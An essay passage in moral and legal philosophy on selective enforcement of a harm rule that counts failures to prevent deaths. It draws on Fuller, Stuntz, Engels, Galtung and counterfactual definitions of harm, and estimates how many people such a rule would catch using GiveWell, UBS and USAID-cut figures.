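# Selective enforcement when a harm rule counts omissions and nearly everyone breaks it

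## The problem: a rule that nearly everyone breaks

An omission-inclusive harm rule forbids both causing a harm and failing to prevent one. Most states, firms and well-off people could prevent some death that they do not prevent, so nearly all of them break such a rule. An enforcer must either stop enforcing the rule or choose which of the many violators to target. Moral philosophers have worked on one half of this problem, the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and legal scholars have worked on the other, laws that almost everybody breaks.

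Suppose an enforcer, which might be a court, a coalition of states or an AI system, has a single instruction: constrain anyone whose conduct leads to a preventable death, meaning one that some identifiable actor could have averted with the means it had at the time. The enforcer finds a government that cut its vaccine budget, after which children died of measles; a firm that kept the price of a drug high while patients who could not pay for it died; and a household that saved its spare money when giving the same sum to a clinic would have kept someone alive. The rule covers all three, along with the neighboring government, the firm's competitors and most of the other households on the street.

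### Acts, omissions and the missing safe harbour

An omission is not doing something one was able to do. The distinction between acts and omissions is close to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, but the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two examples. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and so seems to do harm by inaction. A benefactor who phones his attorney to cancel a direct debit, and so lets a starving child die, seems to allow harm by an action. Philosophers disagree about how to classify both cases.

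The government in the example looks much like the benefactor. It acted by passing a budget, but the budget only removed a protection, and measles killed the children. The firm declined to lower a price, and the household did nothing. Under a rule that covers only acts, the household is clearly not in breach, the firm probably isn't, and the government's case is debatable.

The enforcer's instruction has no such limit, because of the words "leads to". On the counterfactual account of causation, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of neglected houseplants, which would have lived if their owner had watered them, so the failure to water them caused their death. By the same reasoning, the household's saving is a cause of the death at the clinic. A drafter can bring omissions into a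 rule unintentionally by using an ordinary causal verb and a but-for test, under which an actor causes a death if acting differently would have prevented it. Others include omissions on purpose, and have serious moral arguments for doing so.

Once omissions count, actors may lose their safe harbour, a course of conduct that guarantees they are not in breach. Under a rule that forbids only acts, the safe harbour is to refrain. A person can refrain from poisoning everyone on earth at once, even while asleep. Refraining is not always easy. The encyclopedia describes someone who must cling to a tree to stop a light vehicle with failed brakes from rolling into a pedestrian. But sparing one person hardly ever prevents anyone from sparing another, whereas rescues compete for the same money and time.

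Suppose a household has money for *m* rescues, but *n* people will die without rescue, and *n* is larger than *m*. The household could save any one of the *n*. Whatever it does, at least *n − m* of them will die, and each of those would have lived had the household spent its money differently. If the enforcer applies the rule to each death separately, a household with money for two rescues and ten people in need breaches the rule eight times even if it gives everything away, and ten times if it keeps everything. A household can comply only if *n* is no larger than *m*, and in reality *n* is always larger.

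A drafter can give the rule a safe harbour by requiring only that each actor save as many people as it can. But a household would have to spend all its spare money to comply, and very few households will, so the number of violators stays enormous under either wording.

### All, none or some

Write *V* for the number of violators and *C* for enforcement capacity, the number of violators the enforcer can constrain in a given period. As long as *V* is no larger than *C*, the enforcer constrains them all and nothing further needs deciding. When *V* is larger than *C*, it has these options:

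- Constrain all the violators. The definition of *C* makes this impossible.
- Constrain none. This is possible and perfectly even-handed, and it leaves the rule idle. The government goes on cutting its vaccine budget.
- Constrain some. The enforcer picks at most *C* targets out of *V*, and for that it needs a selection criterion, a ground for taking these violators and leaving the others alone.

The rule gives no ground for choosing among violators. It sorts conduct only into breach and no breach, and all *V* violators are in breach. An enforcer that may act only on what the rule contains therefore faces paralysis, since it cannot apply the rule to everyone and has no permitted way to apply it to a few. A prosecutor with wide discretion avoids this paralysis because she can choose whom to charge.

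Enforcing a rule about deaths against the worst violators first requires a measure of who is worst. The government may rank first by total deaths, and the firm by deaths per dollar of profit it would have had to give up. A comfortable household could rank above both if the measure is how little the violator would have missed the money. The instruction to start with the worst doesn't specify which measure to use. A drafter can write one into the rule, and an enforcer can publish one and keep to it. Selection is arbitrary only when neither the rule nor any reason published in advance supports the basis for it. Needing a criterion from outside the rule therefore doesn't by itself make the choice of targets arbitrary, but someone still has to choose that criterion.

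Drafters sometimes create this problem knowingly. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) imagined a moralist turned lawmaker who has concluded that gambling for high stakes is harmful enough to forbid. The lawmaker cannot find a formula that separates it from small-stakes games, which are an innocent amusement, so he is tempted to ban all gambling and leave the prosecutor to tell the innocent from the harmful. Fuller remarked that people euphemistically call this "selective enforcement". He warned that extending it would be dangerous, and thought it already pervasive in the law enforcement of his day. Similarly, the drafter of the instruction about preventable deaths could not say which failures to help are the serious ones, and so forbade them all.

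### How the selection criterion becomes the working rule

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and an enforcer that can constrain ten of them a year, always choosing violators. In the first case, twelve residents break the rule. A resident we know nothing about has a 1 per cent chance of being constrained that year, while a known violator has a ten in twelve chance, or about 83 per cent. Breaking the rule therefore greatly increases a resident's chance of being constrained.

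Now suppose that 950 people break it. A known violator's chance is ten in 950, or 1.05 per cent, barely more than the 1 per cent for any resident. Finally, suppose the enforcer looks only at landlords, twenty of whom are in breach. A landlord in breach now faces a 50 per cent chance and everyone else faces none. A resident who wants to predict or avoid enforcement can ignore the rule and look to the enforcer's criterion, so the standard people can actually use to guide their conduct is now "do not be a landlord".

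This also answers the objection that every law is enforced selectively. Police miss many burglars, but people don't conclude that the law against burglary is empty. Most people are not burglars, so burglary is like the town with twelve violators, where breaking the rule still carries nearly all the information.

Speed limits create a situation like the other town's. The criminal law scholar William Stuntz opened his book *The Collapse of American Criminal Justice* with them, and *Nation of Laws?*, a review in the magazine First Things, describes his reasoning. Nearly all drivers exceed the posted limit, so the real limit is whatever the police force patrolling that road decides to enforce. Officers can be severe with some drivers and not others, and use speeding as an excuse to stop a car and look for other crimes. "Too much law amounts to no law at all," Stuntz wrote. He saw the same pattern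 in drug and gun laws, and connected it with racial disparities in imprisonment.

Ten years earlier, Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, had made the point more generally. He argued that legal definitions of crimes do much less to determine who is punished than people suppose, and that their main effect is to empower prosecutors, the system's "real lawmakers". Stuntz opens by asking whether someone could work out from reading the code what conduct will land a person in prison, which is a good test for any rule of this kind. He thought that a reader who tried this with American codes would be seriously misled.

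His evidence comes from one country and mostly from laws against acts, and "no law at all" is too strong even for speeding. A trooper who stops only the fastest cars is using a criterion that follows the purpose of the limit. A driver who keeps to the posted limit is also safe from a speeding ticket, however many others are breaking it. Because drivers can leave the pool of violators by slowing down, a visible round of fines might bring *V* down closer to *C*. The problem is worse under a rule that counts every preventable death and offers no safe harbour, because punishment cannot shrink the pool. A household that responds to punishment by giving away all its money is still in breach over the people it could not reach.

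### Fuller on laws that nobody can obey

Fuller's best-known treatment of bad lawmaking is a parable in which a king named Rex tries to reform the laws of his realm and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement listed in Luban's *Natural Law as Professional Ethics* (2000): laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey in practice and constant through time, and officials should administer them as announced. The requirement that people be able to obey matters first here. INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, an Indian teaching text, reproduces Fuller's remark that when a lawgiver demands the impossible, the effect is "to unmake law".

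On the usual reading, Fuller held that a ruler who violates these requirements produces no law at all, rather than bad law. Luban reports that many theorists accept this, but that most reject Fuller's further claim that the requirements are moral principles. We can see what happens to an enforcer without settling that dispute.

People must be able to obey the law, and officials must administer it as announced. If officials apply an impossible law, they unjustly punish people for what those people could not have avoided. If they ignore the breaches, the law in practice no longer matches the law on paper. Applying the law to only a few people combines both faults, because officials punish those few for what they could not avoid and leave everyone else under an announced rule that no official applies to them. An official who keeps her selection criterion to herself is also governing by secret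 law, since that criterion is now the working rule. Rex tried that too, and his subjects resented it because they wanted to know in advance which of their actions would be illegal.

How much of this carries over depends on the rule's wording. If the rule counts each preventable death separately, full compliance is strictly impossible, since a household with money for two rescues cannot save ten people in need. If the rule requires each actor to save as many people as they can, compliance is possible, but hardly anyone will comply. Officials who enforce this second version against a handful of people are not punishing the unavoidable, but they are still administering a different rule from the one they announced.

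### Asking too much is a separate fault

The more familiar complaint against rules that count omissions is that they ask too much of people. Fuller's distinction between a morality of duty and a morality of aspiration captures this complaint too. Duty covers the basic requirements of living together, while aspiration concerns excellence and the full use of human powers. Someone who fails in duty does wrong, but someone who fails in aspiration only falls short. Fuller pictured a scale running from the plainest duties up to the highest aspirations, with a pointer marking where duty stops, and he described moral argument as an undeclared war over the pointer's position. Anyone who says the household did not owe anybody its savings is saying that the rule sets the pointer too high. Fuller thought that the law cannot compel excellence and has to work from duty.

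The enforcement problem can arise however much or little a rule demands. Suppose everyone agrees that each household owes ten dollars a year to a vaccine fund. Hardly anybody could call that harsh, and a household that pays is fully protected from liability. But if twenty million households fail to pay and the enforcer can handle 10,000 cases a year, it reaches one violator in 2,000 and still needs a ground for choosing which. A rule requiring the three companies that run a country's nuclear reactors to spend most of their profits on safety may well be unfair to them, but an enforcer that can handle three cases can apply it to all three without having to choose.

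In practice the two faults tend to occur together, because more people break a more demanding rule. But an argument about one does not settle the other. If a philosopher proves that the household did owe its savings to the clinic, then the household broke the rule, but the enforcer still faces just as many violators. Nor would proving that punishment depends on chance show that the household owed nothing.

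Luban's reading of Fuller helps to explain why. He treats the eight requirements as a professional ethics, a set of standards for making and applying laws well, so an official can fail to meet them while the duty she is trying to enforce remains real. He also takes from Fuller the idea that not every end can be turned into workable law. Preventing deaths is about as good an end as a lawmaker could have, but a rule that forbids every failure to prevent one may still be the wrong way to pursue it.

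## Writing the rule: how failures to help come to count as harm

A drafter can make a harm rule cover failures to help by arguing that letting a person die is as wrong as killing, or by defining violence so broadly that it needs no attacker. She can also argue that people who seem to be standing by are themselves doing harm through institutions they impose on others. All three approaches rely on an assumption about what people owe one another, and so do researchers' attempts to define harm with a formula.

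### Letting die and killing

Friedrich Engels, in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), started from ordinary criminal law. If one man injures another and the victim dies, we call it manslaughter, and if the attacker knew that the injury would be fatal, we call it murder. Engels applied the same reasoning to English society, which he said kept thousands of workers in conditions in which they could not live, knew that they would die, and let the conditions continue. He called this "social murder", a phrase he took from the workers' press. He thought people fail to recognize it because nobody sees a murderer, the death looks natural, and the offence is "more one of omission than of commission".

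He then had to prove that the conditions killed people and that society knew it. To show that they killed, he used death rates, among other evidence. About one person in 45 died each year in England and Wales, compared with about one in 33 in Manchester and the adjoining districts. These rates were not adjusted for age, so they are weaker evidence than he supposed. His evidence that society knew is better, because he took much of it from the state's own papers. In one official report, leading physicians traced typhus directly to badly ventilated and undrained housing.

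By "society" Engels meant the class in power, the bourgeoisie. In a note he added that this class has a duty to protect the life of every member of society and see that nobody starves. He felt no need to prove this to his German readers, though he conceded that the case would be different for an English bourgeois audience. The charge of murder depends on that duty, because a mill owner who thinks he owes strangers nothing can accept all the death rates and still deny that he killed anyone.

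After his 1974 article "The Marxist Conception of Violence", the philosopher John Harris defended a more general claim in *Violence and Responsibility* (1980), that we are all responsible for the harm we could have prevented. He then asks what follows for a morality that already tells people not to harm others if they can possibly avoid it. The household that saved its spare money probably holds that morality, and would never poison a child to protect its savings. If Harris is right, the household broke its own principle by saving, and a drafter who writes omissions into the rule is only holding the household to what it already believes.

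This pair of cases helps show why people find it persuasive to count failures to help as harm. Two nurses each want a patient dead. One poisons her patient. The other finds hers already poisoned and withholds the antidote she is carrying. Each knows her patient will die, and each patient would have lived if the nurse had behaved differently. Most people would blame the second nurse about as much as the first, and it's hard to see why a rule against harm should excuse her.

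The opposing view is that only the first nurse causes the death, while the second fails to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a natural way to draw the line between doing and allowing harm. It also gives cases that rule out any simple ranking of the two, since failing to feed one's own children is an appalling way of letting someone die, while killing in self-defence can be acceptable. But parents have a special duty to their children, as nurses have to their patients. The household is neither parent nor nurse to the child at the clinic, so it can agree that the second nurse is a killer and deny being one itself.

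Treating killing and letting die as morally equal can also justify killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the two do not differ morally, there should be an outcry over the millions of children whom richer people leave to die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles, but there should also be no objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever that keeps the total number of deaths down. A drafter who wants only the first result should make failure to prevent a death a violation, but a less serious one than killing. Under such a rule, an enforcer may not kill one person to save two.

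### Violence without an attacker

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian founder of peace research, rejected the narrow concept of violence as an actor intentionally killing someone or damaging their health. In *Violence, peace and peace research* (1969), he argued that if peace is the absence of violence, a thoroughly unjust society could still count as peaceful under this concept. He therefore defined violence more broadly, as the cause of the difference between what people could be, in body and mind, and what they are.

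People's potential depends on the knowledge and resources of their time. Galtung's example is tuberculosis. A death from it in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable and so was not violence, but a death from it today, despite all the world's medical resources, is violence. A life expectancy of thirty was not violence in the Neolithic but would be now. He suggested estimating how long people could live from the average lifespan of those who already benefit fully from existing knowledge and resources.

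Violence can therefore increase even if nobody behaves any worse. When a laboratory finds a cure for a fatal disease, it immediately increases how long patients could live, but not how long they actually do. Galtung accepts that violence can grow in this way, though he allows for some lag while new knowledge spreads. Similarly, under a rule about preventable deaths, a discovery may put a firm in breach the next day even though the firm has done nothing new.

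Galtung called violence personal when it has an identifiable perpetrator and structural when it doesn't. In his example, one husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, there is structural violence. Transcend's *Structural Violence Re-Explored*, a later restatement, says that "endless acts of omission" sustain structural violence. Galtung thought that moral systems aimed only at intended violence would catch "the small fry" and miss the larger harm of structural violence.

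An enforcer could not use this definition as it stands, because it doesn't identify a violator. Galtung's test for avoidability is whether society had the means to prevent the death, whoever held them. He noted that people have traditionally tied guilt to intention, while his definition is based only on consequences. He also left open whether those at the top of a deadly social structure may be called assassins. Beyond showing that a death was avoidable, anyone who makes structural violence a punishable offence has to establish that a particular actor should have prevented it.

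The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticized Galtung's account in *Morality and Political Violence* (2008), but *Structural Violence* argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's criticisms. The wider dispute is about what the word "violence" is for. Bufacchi (2005), in *Two Concepts of Violence*, distinguishes those who define violence as intentional, excessive force from those who define it as a violation of rights. Finlay, in *The concept of violence in international theory*, defends a narrow concept and the assumption that violence is especially hard to justify, which gives us reason to distinguish it from other ways of harming people. *Political Disagreement and Conceptions of Violence* warns against Galtung's hope that one extended definition could accommodate people with different politics.

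These criticisms weaken a rule about preventable deaths less than they weaken Galtung's position, since a drafter can forbid letting people die without calling it violence. They matter when her rule applies consequences that were meant for violence in the narrow sense. Suppose a treaty lets a coalition use troops to stop violence, and a court later decides that an underfunded clinic is violence. The treaty would then authorize an invasion over a health budget, although the states that signed it had armies and militias in mind.

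### Harm through institutions

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues instead that the affluent actively harm the world's poor, rather than just failing to help them, by imposing institutions that keep them poor. If he is right, a rule that forbids only acts already covers much of what Engels and Galtung wanted to reach. Engels made a similar accusation when he wrote that the law forced workers to remain in deadly conditions. The same reasoning applies to the firm with the expensive drug. If the price is high because a patent stops competitors from making the drug, then legislators and courts are actively keeping the cheap version from patients, even though the firm appears only to be declining to lower its price.

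An enforcer has to name the particular people who do the imposing and say what each of them did, whereas Engels needed to name only a ruling class. The ministers who negotiated the patent treaty are plausible candidates. A household that voted against them, or whose pension fund owns shares in the firm, is a much weaker one, and the treaty would be the same if that household had never existed.

Pogge's kind of claim is meant to avoid the problem of omissions, but it also needs a baseline. Patients may be worse off under the patent than under a treaty with an exception for poor countries, yet better off than in a world without patents, where perhaps nobody would have developed the drug. Whether the treaty harms them depends on which alternative we compare it with.

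### The counterfactual comparative account

Under the best-known definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the actor not performed it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula that automated systems, such as those that choose drug doses, could use.

In their opening example, a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent of patients survive, so survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments. The researchers argue that doctors prefer the first because it kills no one, whereas for every ten patients treated, the second kills one who would have recovered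 without it.

The comparison gives stranger results for omissions. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides not to, and Bob would have been happier with them, then on this account she has harmed him. Almost everyone would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the philosopher Ben Bradley thought this problem and one other so serious that he proposed giving up the notion of harm.

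The definition treats the household and the child at the clinic the same way as Alice and Bob, although far more is at stake than a set of golf clubs. The child would have been better off if the household had given. A drafter who wants the rule to cover the household but not Alice, or to cover neither, has to add something to the definition.

### Adding a default

Richens and colleagues add a default action, which serves as the baseline. When there is no uncertainty, their measure comes to

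harm = max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)),

where *U*(actual) is how well off the affected person is, and *U*(default) is how well off she would have been had the actor taken the default action. The maximum stops harm from falling below zero, and the researchers count gains separately as benefit. When nobody can be sure what would have happened, they average over the possibilities.

If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, then her action is compared with itself, and the harm is zero. The same is true for anyone who takes the default action, so a fixed default gives actors a safe harbour. The enforcer's instruction about preventable deaths has no fixed default, so it gives them none. For each child who dies, it compares what the household did with the best thing it could have done for that child. Richens and colleagues mention a similar measure, the largest harm over all possible defaults,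 and find it undesirable in every example they explore.

Beckers and colleagues think that measuring harm against a default action can leave some harm uncounted. A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though perhaps blamelessly. But if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the measure counts no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss nearly the same case but use no treatment as the default. That gives the sensible answer, but it also means choosing the default to get the answer one wants.

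Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of well-being, which they call a default utility. An event harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If Bob's default is a life without Alice's clubs, he is not below it and Alice has not harmed him. In their version of the story, the giver is a professional golfer who has bought his loyal caddy new clubs at the start of every season. This year he doesn't, and they find it plausible that he harms the caddy. Similarly, they hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

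This works less well for deaths. The natural default for a child is to be alive, so a household that could have prevented a child's death harms the child after all. If the drafter lowers the default because a child in that district could expect to die, the household no longer counts as harming the child, but neither does someone who poisons the child, because the child ends up no lower than the default. Richens and colleagues notice the same difficulty with a drowning soldier whom an enemy shoots. A default attached to the victim cannot distinguish the poisoner from the household unless the drafter sets a different one for each actor.

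### What the default assumes

Richens and colleagues say their answer about the golf clubs relies on the judgment that Alice has no ethical obligation to give them to Bob. If Alice were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

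The disease that kills half of the untreated shows how much this judgment affects the measured harm. A doctor whose guidelines require the first treatment fails to give it, and the patient dies. Elsewhere, a passing stranger with no duty of care also fails to treat a patient, who dies too. For the doctor, the default is to treat. If the treatment works as often in patients who would otherwise die as in everyone else, it would have saved the doctor's patient with a probability of 0.6, so the doctor's expected harm is 0.6 of a life. For the stranger, the default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero, although Richens and colleagues add that his failure may still be reprehensible. Since both failed to treat a patient who then died, the difference in harm comes entirely from the duty of care.

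The harm done by the government that cut its vaccine budget can be measured against several baselines. Suppose its program saved 1,000 children last year and 700 this year, and a fully funded one would have saved 1,200. Compared with last year, the government is responsible for 300 deaths. Compared with full funding, it is responsible for 500, and compared with no program, it has harmed nobody and benefited 700 children. Using last year as the baseline penalizes governments that were once generous, because a neighboring government that never vaccinated anyone has cut nothing and would be free of blame.

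Harris starts from the duty not to harm, which nearly everyone accepts, and tries to derive a duty to rescue strangers, which many people reject. If the baseline is that people keep their money, not giving is no harm, so the duty to rescue doesn't follow. If the baseline is that they give, not giving is harm, but the drafter has already assumed the duty she wanted to derive. People who defend the household also argue in a circle if they say it owes nothing because it did no harm, since that finding rests on a baseline under which it owed nothing.

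Richens and colleagues reply that some comparison is unavoidable. Nobody can call a treatment effective without saying what it is better than, and they think the same is true of harm. Beckers and colleagues add that an explicit default shows people what they disagree about, for example when they dispute whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed him. I think they are right about analysis.

 

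However, a drafter still has to pick the default and defend it as a claim about what people owe rather than as part of the meaning of "harm".

### Settings the drafter has to fix

Besides a baseline, the drafter has to choose a causal test. The but-for test, the obvious candidate, fails when a second threat would have caused the same loss. If Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have done so, the but-for test finds that Alice did him no harm, because he would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues fix this by ignoring the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve's behavior. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, under which an event can be a cause if the outcome would have been different without it when certain other facts are held as they actually were.

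The broader test can catch people who could not have helped. Richens and colleagues describe an officer standing on the bank while one of his soldiers is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Because the first sharpshooter did not fire, the broader test lets us imagine a rescue in which he still doesn't fire and the soldier survives. Richens and colleagues object that the officer then counts as harming a soldier who would have died whatever the officer did. A drafter could reasonably keep the but-for test for omissions and use the broader one for acts.

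Even for omissions, the but-for test misses deaths that only a group could have prevented. Suppose a clinic needs a generator that costs $100,000, and 1,000 households could each spare $100. None gives, and patients die when the power fails. One household's $100 would not have bought the generator, so no household breaks the rule, although together they could have saved the patients. To hold the households responsible, the drafter has to treat the group as one actor or give each household a duty to contribute its share.

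The rule may also depend on what people know. Engels called the deaths murder rather than manslaughter because the ruling class knew that thousands would die, though not which thousands. If that statistical knowledge is enough, anyone who has read about child mortality knows enough to be in breach. Requiring knowledge of a particular person in danger would excuse most households, but it would also excuse a minister who cuts a vaccine budget after reading a forecast of the deaths.

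A cost ceiling limits how much an actor must give up before its failure to help stops counting as harm. Harris starts from the principle that we should not harm others if we can possibly avoid it, which has no obvious ceiling. The wording of a ceiling matters as much as the amount, because only a ceiling on the total lets an actor stop helping at some point without breaking the rule. Suppose each rescue costs a household $50. If the rule excuses only rescues that cost more than $100, the household must keep paying until it has nothing left. If the rule instead excuses the household once it has spent $1,000 in a year, it can stop after twenty rescues that year.

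Finally, the drafter has to decide how small an effect still counts. Suppose 5,000 households could each pay for mosquito nets that would lower the expected number of deaths in a district by a thousandth of a death. If none pays, five more people die on average. All 5,000 households have then broken the rule if the minimum effect is a ten-thousandth of a death, but none has if the minimum is a hundredth.

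## Counting who breaks the rule

A drafter can estimate how many people a rule will catch before anyone adopts it. Once she has fixed the settings that turn failures to help into harm, she needs only public figures on deaths, prices and wealth. An actor is a violator if some action *a* was open to it such that

cost(*a*) ≤ *c*, and

*P*(survival | *a*) − *P*(survival | what the actor did) ≥ *t*,

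and the actor knew or should have known this. The ceiling *c* is the most that the rule asks an actor to give up, and *t* is the smallest improvement in someone's chance of survival that counts. That person may be identifiable, like a patient lying in front of a nurse, or statistical, like one of the thousands of children in a malaria program, a few of whom would otherwise die.

### The price of a rescue

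Deaths of young children are the easiest to put into the formula, because both their number and the cost of preventing them are public. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports the latest United Nations estimate of 4.9 million deaths before the age of five in 2024, and says that proven, low-cost measures and decent health care could prevent most of them. *Metrics Report 2025*, from GiveWell, an American organization that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, estimates that 87.5 per cent of child deaths in low- and middle-income countries would not happen if children there died at the same rate as children in rich countries. GiveWell counts 4.33 million such deaths a year in the poorer of these countries, so about 3.8 million are preventable by this measure. A donor could not prevent all of them cheaply, since rich countries also owe their low death rates to hospitals,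 sewers and high incomes.

GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that, averaged over its grants from 2022 to 2024, saving a life cost about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their infants, and $5,500 through mosquito nets. For vitamin A, GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* gives a range of $1,000 to $8,500 depending on the place.

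GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* reports that GiveWell staff, looking for errors, found that ignoring an overlapping antibiotic program might make vitamin A look about 20 per cent more cost-effective than it is. A drafter can reasonably use $4,500 as a central cost estimate, provided she checks that her count still holds at $1,000 and at $8,500.

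### How small a gain counts

A gift to a malaria program rarely makes a large difference to any one person. GiveWell (2021) gave an example from Guinea in which $4,500 bought 1,001 nets. About 795 would be in use, covering 1,431 people, and deaths in that group would fall from twelve a year to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years a net lasts, that would avert 1.3 deaths, which GiveWell reduced to one because other funders would move some of their money elsewhere in response.

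Averting 1.3 deaths among 1,431 people raises each person's chance of survival by about one in 1,100 on average. If the drafter sets *t* at 1 per cent and applies it to each person separately, failing to pay for nets never breaks the rule, however rich the actor, because more money would cover more people without increasing the benefit to each. If she adds up the gains across people, $4,500 averts one expected death and $45 averts a hundredth of one, so anyone who could have paid $45 and didn't breaks the rule.

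Adding up the gains also means that a household that spends its last savings on one child does not break the rule by failing to help another, because switching children would not have lowered the total number of deaths. The counts below therefore use totals, with *t* set first at one expected death and then at 0.01 expected deaths.

### Three settings

At the broadest setting, the rule covers any rescue the actor can pay for, so *c* is everything it owns. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that just over 41 per cent of adults own less than $10,000, down from nearly 75 per cent in 2000 (Fortune, 2026). *The Global Wealth Report 2025 by UBS*, AdvisorAnalyst's summary of the previous year's edition, puts the same share at 1.55 billion people. The other 59 per cent would be about 2.2 billion people. All of them own more than a rescue costs, though many would have to sell or borrow against a home to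 pay for one.

These figures leave out about 1.8 billion adults. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets that hold over 92 per cent of global wealth. Those markets have about 3.8 billion adults, by the earlier edition's count, while the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* counts 5.6 billion worldwide. The adults left out hold less than 8 per cent of the world's wealth, but some of them could certainly find $4,500, so 2.2 billion is a minimum.

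If *t* is lowered to a hundredth of a death, most of the remaining people break the rule too. According to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025), an adult in the poorer half of the world owns about $7,550 on average. Many people in that half have nothing to spare, but a great many who could never pay $4,500 could pay $45.

Suppose the rule asks for no more than 1 per cent of an actor's wealth in a year. Only people who own at least $450,000 could then avert a whole expected death within that limit. UBS counted about 60 million adults with at least $1 million in its 2025 edition, so at least that many break the rule, or about one adult in a hundred. If *t* is a hundredth of a death, anyone who owns at least $4,500 breaks it, and the count is again above 2.2 billion.

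The narrowest setting covers only people who were specifically placed to prevent a death, such as a parent, a nurse on duty or the minister in charge of vaccines. Nobody has published a world count of these people, but a generous upper limit can be calculated. If each of the 4.9 million child deaths had five people in that position, and nobody was counted twice, there would be about 25 million of them, fewer than one adult in 200. The real number must be far lower, because the same minister would be counted for many deaths and many parents had neither the money nor a clinic within reach.

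| What the rule covers | Adults in breach if *t* is one expected death | Adults in breach if *t* is a hundredth of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Any rescue the actor can pay for | At least 2.2 billion | Probably most of 5.6 billion |
| Rescues within 1 per cent of the actor's wealth | At least 60 million | At least 2.2 billion |
| Child deaths the actor was specifically placed to prevent | 25 million at most | 25 million at most |

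The minimums in the table hold across GiveWell's range of prices. Even at $8,500 a life, everyone with $10,000 can afford a rescue, and a millionaire can pay for one with 1 per cent of their wealth. The choice of *t* affects the count far more than the price does. Under the 1 per cent ceiling, it moves the count from about one adult in a hundred to two in five, though a reader of the finished rule might take it for a technical detail.

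For a firm, the drafter can use annual profit in place of wealth. A company with an annual profit of $450,000 could avert one expected death with 1 per cent of it, and a company with a profit of $4,500 could avert a hundredth of an expected death, so at the lower *t* nearly every profitable business breaks the rule. Under the narrowest setting, most of them no longer break it, but firms such as the only maker of a drug still do.

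Almost every government breaks the rule under the first two settings, since even a small national budget is many times larger than $4,500. Generous governments break it too. Norway gives 1.09 per cent of its national income in aid, well above the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent, but it could still pay for one more vaccination campaign.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States suspended most of its foreign aid, and in March it announced it would cancel 83 per cent of the programs run by its aid agency, USAID. *Financing the transition*, a paper on how poorer countries can keep paying for disease control, puts the fall in health aid from all donors at about 21 per cent in a single year. Most of that fall came from a cut of more than $9 billion in American funding. Britain, France and Germany also reduced their aid.

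The best-known estimate of the consequences comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*. They grouped each year from 2001 to 2021 in 133 low- and middle-income countries by how much USAID money the country received per person. They then used a statistical model to compare death rates across these funding levels, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes in income, sanitation, health care and other conditions. At the highest level, above about $7 a person, mortality was 15 per cent lower at all ages and 32 per cent lower among children under five than at the lowest level. Deaths from injuries, which this aid should hardly affect, were not significantly associated with funding. This makes it more likely that the aid itself lowered the other death rates.

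The researchers then simulated each country up to 2030, once with USAID funding held at its 2023 level and once with it cut by 83 per cent in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The simulated cuts led to about 14 million more deaths (uncertainty interval 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

The 14 million is a projection for five years with no USAID funding at all, though people often quote it as the result of the cuts already made. It makes no allowance for other donors stepping in. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute where several of the researchers work, called it the most probable scenario under the policies of the time and said the outcome would depend on how governments responded. Private donors have replaced little of the money so far. GiveWell spent $53 million in its 2025 reporting year on urgent needs that the cuts created, less than 1 per cent of the American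 reduction in health aid.

It is also uncertain how many deaths USAID was preventing. Cavalcanti and colleagues caution that their study design supports a causal interpretation but doesn't prove it. If other donors spent more in the same countries in the same years, the estimate may include deaths that their spending prevented. The researchers estimate that USAID prevented an average of about 4.4 million deaths a year in the past, but they forecast that a complete shutdown would cause about 2.4 million a year, so the number depends heavily on the method even within one paper.

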